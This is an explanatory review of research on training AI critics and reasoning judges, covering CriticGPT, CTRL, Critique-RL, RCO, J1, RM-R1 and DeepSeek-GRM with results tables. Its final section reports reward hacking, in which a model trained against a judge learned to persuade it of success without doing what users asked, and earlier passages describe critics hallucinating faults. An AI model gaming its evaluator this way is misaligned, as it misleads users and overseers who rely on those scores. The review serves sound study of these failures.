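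On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, but assisted raters only 20.6%. Assisted raters did better where Sonnet was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% unaided and 61.7% assisted). With another kind of assistance, in which Gemini divided the task into parts, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people still corrected fewer of the model's errors. These comparisons between conditions don't prove that the assistance caused the difference.

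The assistants in that study proposed answers rather than criticising someone else's work, so the effect may be smaller with a critic. But a critique usually gives reasons for its judgment, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that this can lead people to rely too much on a model. Raters who saw an assistant's judgment with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. OpenAI reported a similar problem with CriticGPT, whose hallucinated bugs sometimes led contractors to make labelling mistakes.

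### Beyond inserted bugs

To test whether the critic could find faults outside its training data, McAleese and colleagues ran it, without the search, on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

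The critic had found some real problems in unfamiliar kinds of work. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% counts only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If it reported one in a quarter of all the answers rated flawless, the contractors would have downgraded 24% of that quarter, or 6% of the total, which is no more than unaided contractors downgraded. The critic would still have saved work by showing them where to look, but it wouldn't have revealed more bad answers.

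The reward model could make this kind of screening more efficient. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward scores, contractors were more likely to find a real problem and less likely to see a hallucinated one.

On code, the critic without the search did better, relative to ChatGPT, on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A comment about such an error would seldom have matched the bug the contractor knew about, so training seldom rewarded it. The search improved results on both sets of bugs, but a developer who trains a critic on inserted bugs still needs to test it on natural ones.

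Critiques didn't significantly help contractors with the harder code in the competition programming test described earlier. However, the researchers ran that test with an early critic and no search, so it doesn't show how well the final version would have done.

The code in the main tests was also much simpler than what a coding agent works on. The altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the critic saw no other files or repository. The researchers did not study complex bugs spread across many lines. They acknowledged that the critic still produced many hallucinated bugs and nitpicks.

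One example in the paper includes both useful and poor criticism. A function was supposed to open files only in the folder `/safedir`, but the code merely checked whether the path started with that text. A file in a folder called `/safedir-old` would pass the check, and CriticGPT correctly flagged the problem with similarly named folders. The same critique also listed as a fault that the function couldn't write to files, although the task hadn't asked for that.

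The researchers never tested whether ratings made with the critic's help would produce a better ChatGPT, the project's goal. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, but noted that a critic's own biases could make the data worse. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described a later OpenAI code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

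### Making inserted bugs more realistic

Researchers had already seen how badly a bug detector can do when its training bugs differ from real ones. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022), He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev trained a small model on code in which a program had randomly replaced one variable with another. The model was almost perfect on new bugs made the same way. On real bugs of the same type, its recall fell by 56%, and when they added a realistic amount of correct code, its precision dropped to 3%.

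They got much better results by training in two stages, first on many artificial bugs and then on a few hundred real ones mixed with a large amount of correct code. Neither stage worked as well alone. CriticGPT's bugs were harder than these random changes, and its model was far more capable, so there is no reason to expect such a large drop. But the results suggest a modest number of natural bugs might help a critic trained mainly on inserted ones.

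Language models can also supply the bugs. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs in software repositories. They either told it to break the code deliberately or asked it to add a feature and kept the result if it accidentally broke an existing test. Most of the deliberate bugs were either errors in tracking a program's state or code that changes shared data by mistake, as in the contractor's list example. The accidental bugs were more varied and closer to the mix in real projects.

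The accidental bugs were also harder for strong models to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones, while GPT-5 repaired 53.4% of the accidental bugs and 67.8% of the deliberate ones. An agent trained to repair accidental bugs performed 2% better than one trained on deliberate bugs, with about half as much data. That study trained agents to fix bugs rather than review code, so it did not test whether a critic would benefit in the same way. Using accidental bugs would still keep a main advantage of CriticGPT's method, because the failing test gives raters a known fault to look for.

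McAleese and colleagues had suggested training models to insert subtle errors, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *SPC*. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one to insert an error into a correct step of a solution and the other, the critic, to judge whether a step was correct. To check that a change was harmful, they had another model finish the solution several times from each version of the step. They accepted the change as an error only if this model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic received a reward of +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the other copy received the opposite reward.

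On ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, the untrained base judged 62.8% of steps correctly. SFT on critiques selected with human labels raised this to 70.8%, and two rounds of RL with inserted errors raised it to 77.7%. The trained critic did better than prompted GPT-4o (70.1%) and a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (75.2%), though both are now old. More than half of the improvement came from SFT, before the two copies began competing, so the method still depended heavily on earlier human work.

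The contest also had to remain difficult for the critic. After the first round, the error-inserting copy fooled the newest critic only 13.2% of the time, and further training on those errors lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers reached the final accuracy of 77.7% by collecting errors in a contest with an older critic, which the same copy fooled 32.5% of the time. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a model to detect false statements. Even after one round of training, new false statements soon did little to improve the detector, so the researchers had to keep training the model that wrote them.

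## CTRL and Critique-RL: critics rewarded when the revision succeeds

CriticGPT depended on contractors to insert bugs and rank critiques. A year earlier, *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had turned online discussions into training data for a 7-billion-parameter critic at Meta. The paper treated top-level comments on Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums as answers and replies to them as critiques. It kept replies that contained words such as "wrong" or "agree", or that had led someone to edit the answer, and then filtered them by votes. A reply that called an answer wrong needed more votes than the answer.

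Shepherd also used expert annotations, bought at a quoted price of $8 each. The annotators saw the correct answer beside the one they had to criticise, which made faults easier to spot. At that price, the 1,317 examples left after filtering would have cost about $10,500. People preferred Shepherd's critiques to those of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) about half the time. Shepherd offered more useful suggestions but also gave more wrong verdicts. These tests used GPT-4, a stronger model, only as a judge.

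In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 255,864 critiques of answers from 17 models, which they considered much cheaper than human feedback. They trained the 13-billion-parameter critic UltraCM on these critiques. But to cover a new kind of task, a developer still needs new critiques from a stronger model and has no independent check that they are right, although tests can provide one for code.

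### CTRL: from test results to critiques

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the annotator with a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs code against tests. Its method, CTRL, rewards a critique if the author's revised code passes. *RealCritic* grades critiques in much the same way, but CTRL uses the outcome for training.

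The critic and the author both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the author stayed fixed throughout. The training set contained 18,820 competitive programming problems. Each critique had to contain an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, but no ready-made solution. The researchers first produced critiques for the model to imitate:

1. The author writes a solution, and the sandbox runs it on the problem's tests.
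2. A template turns the result into a hint. If the code fails some tests, the hint gives an input with the expected and actual outputs. If the code crashes, the hint gives the error. If it fails every test, the hint recommends asking for a fresh start, and if it passes them all, the hint recommends brief praise.
3. The model writes a critique with the hint in view but has instructions not to mention it. The researchers discard any critique that does.
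4. They remove the hint and fine-tune the model on the critique, so it has to learn to write such critiques from the problem and the code alone.

In the RL stage, the critic writes eight critiques of each solution without seeing any test results. The author revises the code once for each critique, and the sandbox runs the eight revisions. A critique earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then uses the reward relative to the group:

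$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If three revisions pass, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The three successful critiques get a value of about +1.3, which makes similar critiques more likely, and the other five get about −0.8. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that solution. Xie and colleagues had first tried a method in which a second network predicts the reward, but its predictions were too unstable.

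This needs no human labels, but it needs a lot of computation. With four solutions per problem and eight critiques per solution, one pass through the data takes about 600,000 critiques and as many revisions.

### Results with the same author and a stronger one

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the author. Figures are percentages of all problems, and the columns for fixed and broken solutions cover one round of critique and revision.

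| Critic | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken | Solved after one round | Solved after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.88 | |
| Untrained base | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 | 9.21 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 | 12.48 |
| CTRL after SFT only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 | not reported |
| CTRL after SFT and RL | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 | 16.24 |

CTRL's lead over GPT-4o after one round comes entirely from breaking fewer right solutions, since GPT-4o fixed slightly more wrong ones. Initially, 7.88% of solutions were right. After SFT alone, the critic led the author model to break 38% of these (3.03 points), and RL cut this to 11%. The untrained base model also reached an 11.76% pass rate in one round when it was shown the test results, so CTRL's training helped about as much here as access to the tests.

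The critic never practised more than one round, yet further rounds helped. If each round fixed the same share $f$ of wrong solutions and broke the same share $b$ of right ones, the share solved would change as follows:

$$p_{t+1}=(1-b)\,p_t+f\,(1-p_t)$$

The one-round results give $f$ = 5.1% and $b$ = 10.8%. If those rates held in every round, CTRL would solve 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five. It actually solved 14.2%, 15.2% and 16.2%. The early rounds probably fixed the easier mistakes, so a developer can't estimate the value of a long revision loop from its first round.

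Gains were smaller on easier problems. After five rounds, CTRL raised the author's score from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.7% on the basic tasks of MBPP+. GPT-4o's critiques lowered the MBPP+ score to 74.6%. CTRL also led the author to rewrite more of its code, and more programs timed out after revision. On LiveCodeBench, the share that timed out rose from 10.5% of the original solutions to 16.6% after one round.

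Xie and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the author to see whether a critic could help a stronger model than the one it trained with. These are the percentages solved after five rounds:

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained base | 19.52 | 35.54 | 76.08 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 20.61 | 35.18 | 76.61 |
| CTRL | 25.45 | 34.11 | 77.94 |

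On CodeContests, the trained critic gave GPT-4o help that GPT-4o could not give itself. On LiveCodeBench, the critic was less useful to GPT-4o than its own untrained base model. GPT-4o was a leading general model at the time, so this is a comparison with a frontier model, but not with a reasoning model. Reasoning models were already available and might have been much stronger reviewers.

### Lucky revisions and wasted advice

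The reward in CTRL depends on what the author does as well as on the critique. Suppose a program has a bug (the numbers here are invented). After an accurate critique, the author fixes it 60% of the time. After a critique that blames the wrong line, the author still fixes it 30% of the time, because it rereads the code and notices the real bug. With one revision for each critique, there are three possible outcomes:

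- Only the accurate critique earns the reward: 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.
- Only the false critique earns it: 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%.
- Both or neither earn it: 46%.

So in 58% of comparisons, the two critiques get the same reward or the false one gets more. Training can still work, because the accurate critique gets twice the reward on average. Sampling more revisions per critique also helps. With five, the accurate critique gets the higher average reward 75% of the time and the false one 9% of the time.

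More samples can't help when right and wrong verdicts earn nearly the same average reward. If the original code is correct and the author ignores 95% of false alarms, a false alarm earns an average of 0.95, barely less than correct approval. If the code is wrong but the problem is far too hard for the author, even a perfect critique earns almost nothing. In both cases, the reward does little to teach the critic to judge the code correctly.

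CTRL's results fit this pattern. Its score for judging solutions, the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing code, rose from 61.2% to 68.6% with SFT, and RL then raised it only to 69.1%. Almost all the improvement came from SFT, in which the critic learned to imitate critiques written with the test results in view.

### Critique-RL: verdicts first, then advice

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found the same weakness in mathematics. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school word problems with several rewards based on the revision. A reward for a correct revised answer made the critic too cautious, so the author kept its wrong answers. A reward for the change in correctness unsurprisingly had the same effect, since it only subtracts a value for the original answer, which the critique can't influence. A reward of 1 for a fixed answer and only 0.2 for a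 right answer left intact made the critic too aggressive, and the author changed more right answers to wrong ones. Each of these rewards made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

Critique-RL therefore has two stages. Both follow SFT on 6,000 critiques that a small Qwen model wrote, which the researchers filtered by whether the revision was correct. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and the revision doesn't count. In Stage II, training maximises

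$$r_{\text{refine}}+\beta_1 r_{\text{dis}}-\beta_2\,\text{KL}$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 for a correct revision, $r_{\text{dis}}$ is the verdict reward from Stage I, and KL measures how far the critic has moved from its Stage I version. The last two terms are there to preserve its judgment while it learns to give better advice. The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, so the relative weight of verdicts and revisions is unclear.

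In the main tests, a 7-billion-parameter critic reviewed answers from an author model of the same size. The researchers had also trained the author model to revise in response to critiques. The table shows the author model's final accuracy in percent. The training data included problems from MATH, GSM8K and AQuA, but none from SVAMP or TheoremQA.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
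|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | 80.3 | 19.4 |
| SFT only | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 83.0 | 20.5 |
| CTRL's method | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 21.1 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 21.4 |

Verdict accuracy improved more, reaching 85.2% on MATH, compared with 71.4% for CTRL's method. The average gain over having no critic was 9.0 points on the training benchmarks and 5.7 points on the other two. Most of that 5.7-point gain came from SVAMP, whose simple word problems are much like GSM8K's. On TheoremQA, which includes university-level physics and finance, Critique-RL beat CTRL's method by only 0.3 points.

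Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 3-billion-parameter version.

| Version | MATH, final accuracy | MATH, verdict accuracy | AQuA, final accuracy | AQuA, verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| No Stage I | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| No Stage II | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage II without the terms that preserve verdicts | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |

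The loss in the last row is the clearest evidence that training a critic to improve revisions can make its verdicts less accurate. On AQuA, a critic that had already learned to give good verdicts lost 6.6 points of verdict accuracy when Stage II did nothing to preserve it. Skipping Stage I did less harm, probably because Stage II still rewarded correct verdicts.

The critic was less useful to stronger authors. With Qwen2.5-72B as the author, accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%. On TheoremQA, the critic's verdict accuracy was 46.6%, about twice that of the other trained critics. But this author got only 21.4% of those problems right, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right almost 79% of the time. The other critics scored between 21% and 23%, about what a reviewer would get by approving everything. Critique-RL had partly corrected that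 tendency to approve, but its verdicts on these unfamiliar problems were still poor.

A developer could instead train the author. On MATH, ordinary RL on the 7-billion-parameter author gave 49.8%, and SCoRe, a method that trains a model to correct itself, gave 56.5%. An author fine-tuned to solve problems and revise its answers, but not trained with RL, reached 58.4% with the Critique-RL critic. The lead over SCoRe is small, but the critic can also review other authors.

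Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade critiques but did not test a frontier model as the critic. With the correct solutions in view, GPT-4o graded 600 critiques that had preceded a successful fix. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality and found the critic's verdict correct in 96.2%. In the other 4% or so, the revision succeeded even though the critic had misjudged the answer. The sample left out critiques that failed to help and false alarms about correct answers, so the critic's overall quality was probably lower.

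### RCO: preferences between revisions

Summaries and conversations can't be checked by running tests, so Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded critiques according to whether a judge preferred the revision to the original. Their method, RCO, samples four critiques of each response and five revisions for each critique. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order, because models may favour whichever response comes first. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The critique's reward is the average over its ten comparisons, so six wins, two ties and two losses give 0.7. Training then adjusts the probability of each critique to match its score, which uses more information than just which of two critiques is better.

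For comparison, the researchers had the same judge choose between the critiques themselves and trained critics on those choices with DPO. When GPT-4 compared revisions with the originals, the average scores out of 100 were as follows:

| Base critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained with RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

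People preferred the critiques LLaMA-3-8B wrote after DPO training to those it wrote before, but the resulting revisions were of similar quality. So a critique can look better without being more useful, which is a good reason to judge it by the revision.

But a preferred revision isn't necessarily correct. The LLaMA-3-8B critic trained with RCO beat a prompted LLaMA-3-70B on GPT-4's preference score, 84.3 to 82.2. On MATH, which has right and wrong answers, models revising their work reached 32.3% with the small trained critic, 25.4% with the same critic untrained, and 36.9% with the large prompted one. Training therefore improved correctness, but less than the preference score suggests. The study used GPT-4 only as a judge, and of these three methods, only CTRL was tested against a frontier model as a critic.

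### Right verdict, invented fault

Like Hu and Chong's rule, Stage I of Critique-RL rewards a correct verdict even when the explanation is false. If a proof has a gap in step 4, a review that rejects it for a nonexistent error in step 2 gets the same reward as one that finds the gap. Rewarding successful revisions reduces this problem somewhat, because an author that tries to repair step 2 will often leave the gap in step 4. However, there is no simple test of whether a revision to a proof succeeded.

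*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and verifies mathematical proofs. It addresses this loophole with meta-verification, a second check on whether the faults in a review actually exist. In the example, this check should accept the review that found the gap and reject the other, even though both gave the right verdict. According to the paper, the check largely reduced hallucinated issues.

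The researchers then used the verifier to train the proof writer, which learned to look for problems in its own proofs and fix them before submitting. As the proofs became harder to verify, the researchers used more computation on verification to label new proofs without human annotators. A verifier that invented faults would have taught the writer to repair sound arguments and added wrong labels to the verifier's own training data. Meta-verification is probably easier than verification because it can concentrate on the steps that a review criticises, but it offers little protection against faults that the review misses.

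## J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM: judges trained by reinforcement learning against prompted reasoning models

A developer can check a program with tests and a mathematics solution against a known answer, but most requests to a language model have neither. The developer can still train a critic with RL, using pairs of answers to the same request in which the better answer is known. As in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, the critic reasons before choosing an answer and earns a reward if it chooses the better one. Researchers call such a model a reasoning judge.

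Four groups published reasoning judges in April and May 2025. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained at Meta. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes judges of 3 and 7 billion. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, whose main version has 27 billion parameters. All four projects borrowed from DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

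### Where the better answer comes from

Whitehouse and colleagues built pairs of answers in which they already knew which was worse, so no one had to label them. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a language model changed each request and answered the changed version, which gave a poor answer to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answers were solutions with the wrong result. The faults were known in advance, as with CriticGPT's inserted bugs, but an answer to the wrong question may not resemble the mistakes that models usually make.

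The other groups used existing comparisons. JudgeLRM's 100,000 training examples carry scores from GPT-4.

| Judge | Source of labels | Reward | Answer order | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Answers made worse on purpose | 1 for the right choice, 0 otherwise | Trains on both orders; one version must be right in both | Often writes its own |
| RM-R1 | Existing preference data | 1 for the right choice, −1 otherwise | No term in the reward | Writes its own for chat; solves reasoning problems first |
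| DeepSeek-GRM | Preference data and labelled answers | 1 if the best answer gets the highest score, −1 otherwise | Shuffles the answers before sampling judgments | Writes its own |
| JudgeLRM | GPT-4's scores | 2 for the right ranking, −1.5 otherwise, plus smaller terms | The prompt asks the judge to ignore order | Fixed in the prompt |

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM both had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. RM-R1's Qwen-based versions trained on about 8,700 judgments by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while DeepSeek-GRM trained on sampled judgments that agreed with the labels.

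In an example from RM-R1, two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained with RL alone preferred the first list because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, classed "vision loss" and certain skin lesions as atypical symptoms, and chose the second list, which was also the labelled answer. But retinal damage is a well-known complication of the disease and can cause vision loss, so RM-R1's reason for the right choice was partly doubtful. Its reward, like others that score only the verdict, can't correct such a mistake.

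### One pair, four judgments

All four groups trained their judges with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same input. CTRL's training did the same with critiques. For example, a judge might write four judgments of the same pair of answers, A and B, where A is better.

| Judgment | Reasoning | Choice | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves the problem and gets the same result as A | A | 1 | +1 |
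| 2 | Prefers A because it is longer | A | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Finds the error in B, then mixes up the labels | B | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Prefers B's friendlier tone | B | 0 | −1 |

The advantage $A_i$ is the same group-relative reward as in CTRL. Here the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. If only judgment 1 had chosen A, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58. If all four judgments had made the same choice, every advantage would have been zero, leaving no training signal.

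GRPO then changes the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|j_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $G$ is the number of judgments (here four), $|j_i|$ is the length of judgment $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote the judgment. The clip limits how far one batch can change the model. If a word in judgment 1 had a probability of 30% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the formula stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 36%. For a word in judgment 3, it stops rewarding a decrease at 24%. The last term penalises drift from the starting model.

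Every word in a judgment gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces judgment 2's bad reason as much as judgment 1's good one, and makes judgment 3's discovery of the error less likely. Over many pairs, solving the problem should lead to the right choice more often than counting words does. But if the longer answer is usually better in the training data, the judge will learn to prefer longer answers.

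The calculation also gives the same advantages for rewards of 1 and 0 as for rewards of 1 and −1. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong choices, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on one small benchmark and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on another. If they used the standard formula, those differences are probably noise, and a small lead on such benchmarks is weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

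JudgeLRM's reward has more levels. If GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 4, a well-formatted judgment with the same scores earns 4.2, one with scores of 7 and 5 earns 3.6, and one that reverses the ranking earns −0.5. The judge can therefore learn even when every judgment in a group ranks the answers correctly.

Training on both orders of each answer pair did not make J1 consistent. On pairs with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 59.2% of the time in one order and 58.4% in the other, but right in both orders for only 39.1% of pairs. A reward that required both choices to be right raised this to 43.9%. A version that scored each answer separately reached 53.8%, though it scored 9.4% of pairs as ties.

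### Against untrained, scalar and reasoning models

*RewardBench* (2024) contains about 3,000 pairs of responses covering chat, reasoning and safety. PPE has two parts, one with votes by chatbot users and the other with responses whose correctness a program can check. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs, and the J1 paper counts a judgment as correct only if it is right with the two responses shown in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent. The scalar reward model outputs only a number.

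| Judge | PPE, user votes | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 32.3 |
| J1, 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, scalar | 68.3 | 66.7 | 81.7 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| J1, 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 60.0 |
| Prompted o1-mini | 65.7 | 71.3 | 87.1 | 64.2 |
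| Prompted DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 68.9 |

Training made the 70-billion-parameter judge much better at recognising correct answers but hardly changed how well it predicted users' votes. The scalar model, with less than half as many parameters, predicted those votes best.

J1 reports in its abstract that its judge beat DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks. In the main comparison, the judge beat R1 on only one of six measures, RewardBench, which Whitehouse and colleagues had also used to choose the version of the model. R1 is almost ten times as large as the 70-billion-parameter judge, but it isn't necessarily slower, because it uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, while the judge uses all 70 billion.

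JudgeLRM-7B's lead over R1 is similarly fragile. On about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people, its F1 score was 75.1% against R1's 72.5%, and the model it was trained from scored 59.8%. Without ties, which made up about a tenth of the test, JudgeLRM-7B scored 83.5% and R1 83.4%. Matching R1 with 7 billion parameters is still a good result, but it comes from one fairly small test.

RM-R1's best version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the strongest scalar model and 77.7% for prompted GPT-4o. Scalar models still led on RewardBench, 95.1% to 91.4%. The main comparison did not include prompted o3, one of the stronger models suggested for writing the training examples, so it doesn't show whether RM-R1 matched such a model.

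RewardBench was also becoming a poor guide to usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when the models were used in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement that tracks those results better. It has 1,865 cases in six groups. In all but one group, each case has one good answer and three bad ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

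Models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, partly because the questions are harder and partly because each one has more answers to compare. If a judge is right in 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will prefer the good answer to all three bad ones only 73% of the time.

### Reasoning, training and repeated sampling

A later study at Meta and Yale helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, which can answer immediately or reason first, agreed with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

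| Qwen3-8B as a judge of pairs | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| Trained | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Reasoning added about 5 points whether or not the judge had been trained, and training added about 10. The same larger model supplied the training labels and the test answers, so some of the 10 points came from learning that model's preferences. The reasoning judge had also been trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning before RL. For the study's judges that scored single answers, RL's main effect was to reduce malformed output from 5–10% of judgments to under 1%.

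RL contributed more when there was no stronger model to imitate. RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% on RewardBench before training and 89.5% after RL alone. Adding instructions to write criteria and sort questions by type raised the score to 90.8%, and imitating stronger models before RL raised it to 91.4%.

However, RewardBench understates the value of training a judge to reason. A version trained only to give the final choice scored 90.9% on RewardBench, nearly the same as RM-R1, but averaged 77.4% across the three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. Most of the gap came from the RMB benchmark, where RM-R1 led by 7.1 points.

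Comparing J1 with an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, gives some idea of what RL adds to training on fixed pairs of judgments. EvalPlanner was trained with DPO on the same 22,000 examples as J1. At 70 billion parameters, J1's overall PPE accuracy was 69.6% and EvalPlanner's was 67.9%. At 8 billion, J1's lead was wider, 59.8% to 54.1%.

For DeepSeek-GRM, repeated sampling mattered as much as RL or more. The judge writes several judgments, each with its own criteria and a score from 1 to 10 for every answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. A separate scalar model can first discard the half of the judgments that look least reliable. These are the average scores on four benchmarks:

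| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Average score |
|---|---|
| After SFT, one judgment | 68.8 |
| After RL, one judgment | 69.9 |
| After RL, 32 judgments | 71.0 |
| After RL, best 16 of 32 judgments | 72.8 |

RL added 1.1 points, voting added another 1.1, and filtering the votes added 1.8. The 1.1 points for voting are measured from the model's most likely output, which scores 69.9 and is what a developer who needs only one judgment would normally use. The paper reports a gain of 3.1 points because it starts from a single randomly sampled judgment, which scores 67.9. For J1, using 32 judgments took 32 times the computation and added only 0.8 points at 70 billion parameters and 1.5 at 8 billion.

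### Against newer general models

The prompted models in these papers are now old, but some recent studies still use them. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, compares its trained judge with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tests 21 judges, including frontier models from April 2026, but all are general models. No study yet seems to have tested J1 or RM-R1 directly against a current frontier model.

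GPT-4o is a particularly weak stand-in for today's best models. *OSReward* (2026) used the same prompt to have 27 general models and its own trained reward models judge whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. Among the general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked above GPT-5, while GPT-4o ranked below even the small GPT-5-nano. RM-R1's lead of a few points over GPT-4o on chat and reasoning questions is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against today's best models. Prompted DeepSeek-R1 already beat J1 on most measures in 2025, so a current frontier model would probably beat J1 by more.

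A small trained judge can still be a sensible choice when it must make a very large number of judgments. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scorer built on Qwen3-1.7B and trained on 500 answers that GPT-4o labelled for about $2.43. When the scorer supplied the reward for training another model, judging took 2.33 hours, compared with 24.98 hours for an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its judgments. The model trained with the small scorer also did better on science questions, scoring 0.643 against 0.594. But GPT-4o also graded that test, which favoured the scorer trained on its labels.

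### Judges as targets

Using a judge to supply the reward for RL is a harder test of it than any benchmark, because the model being trained can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models against several judges and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

When the judge gave a score without reasoning, the models in training eventually earned almost perfect scores from it, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. When the judge reasoned first and had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, both scores rose. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to persuade the judge that it had done well without doing what the user asked.

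The trick also worked on judges not used in the training. GPT-4.1 preferred this small model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Adding warnings to gpt-oss-120b's prompt didn't solve the problem.

The judges' accuracy on a fixed test gave little indication of how models trained against them would turn out. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained with RL alone and a 4-billion-parameter judge first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning both scored 86 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b's ratings fell for models trained against the 8-billion-parameter judge and rose for those trained against the smaller one.

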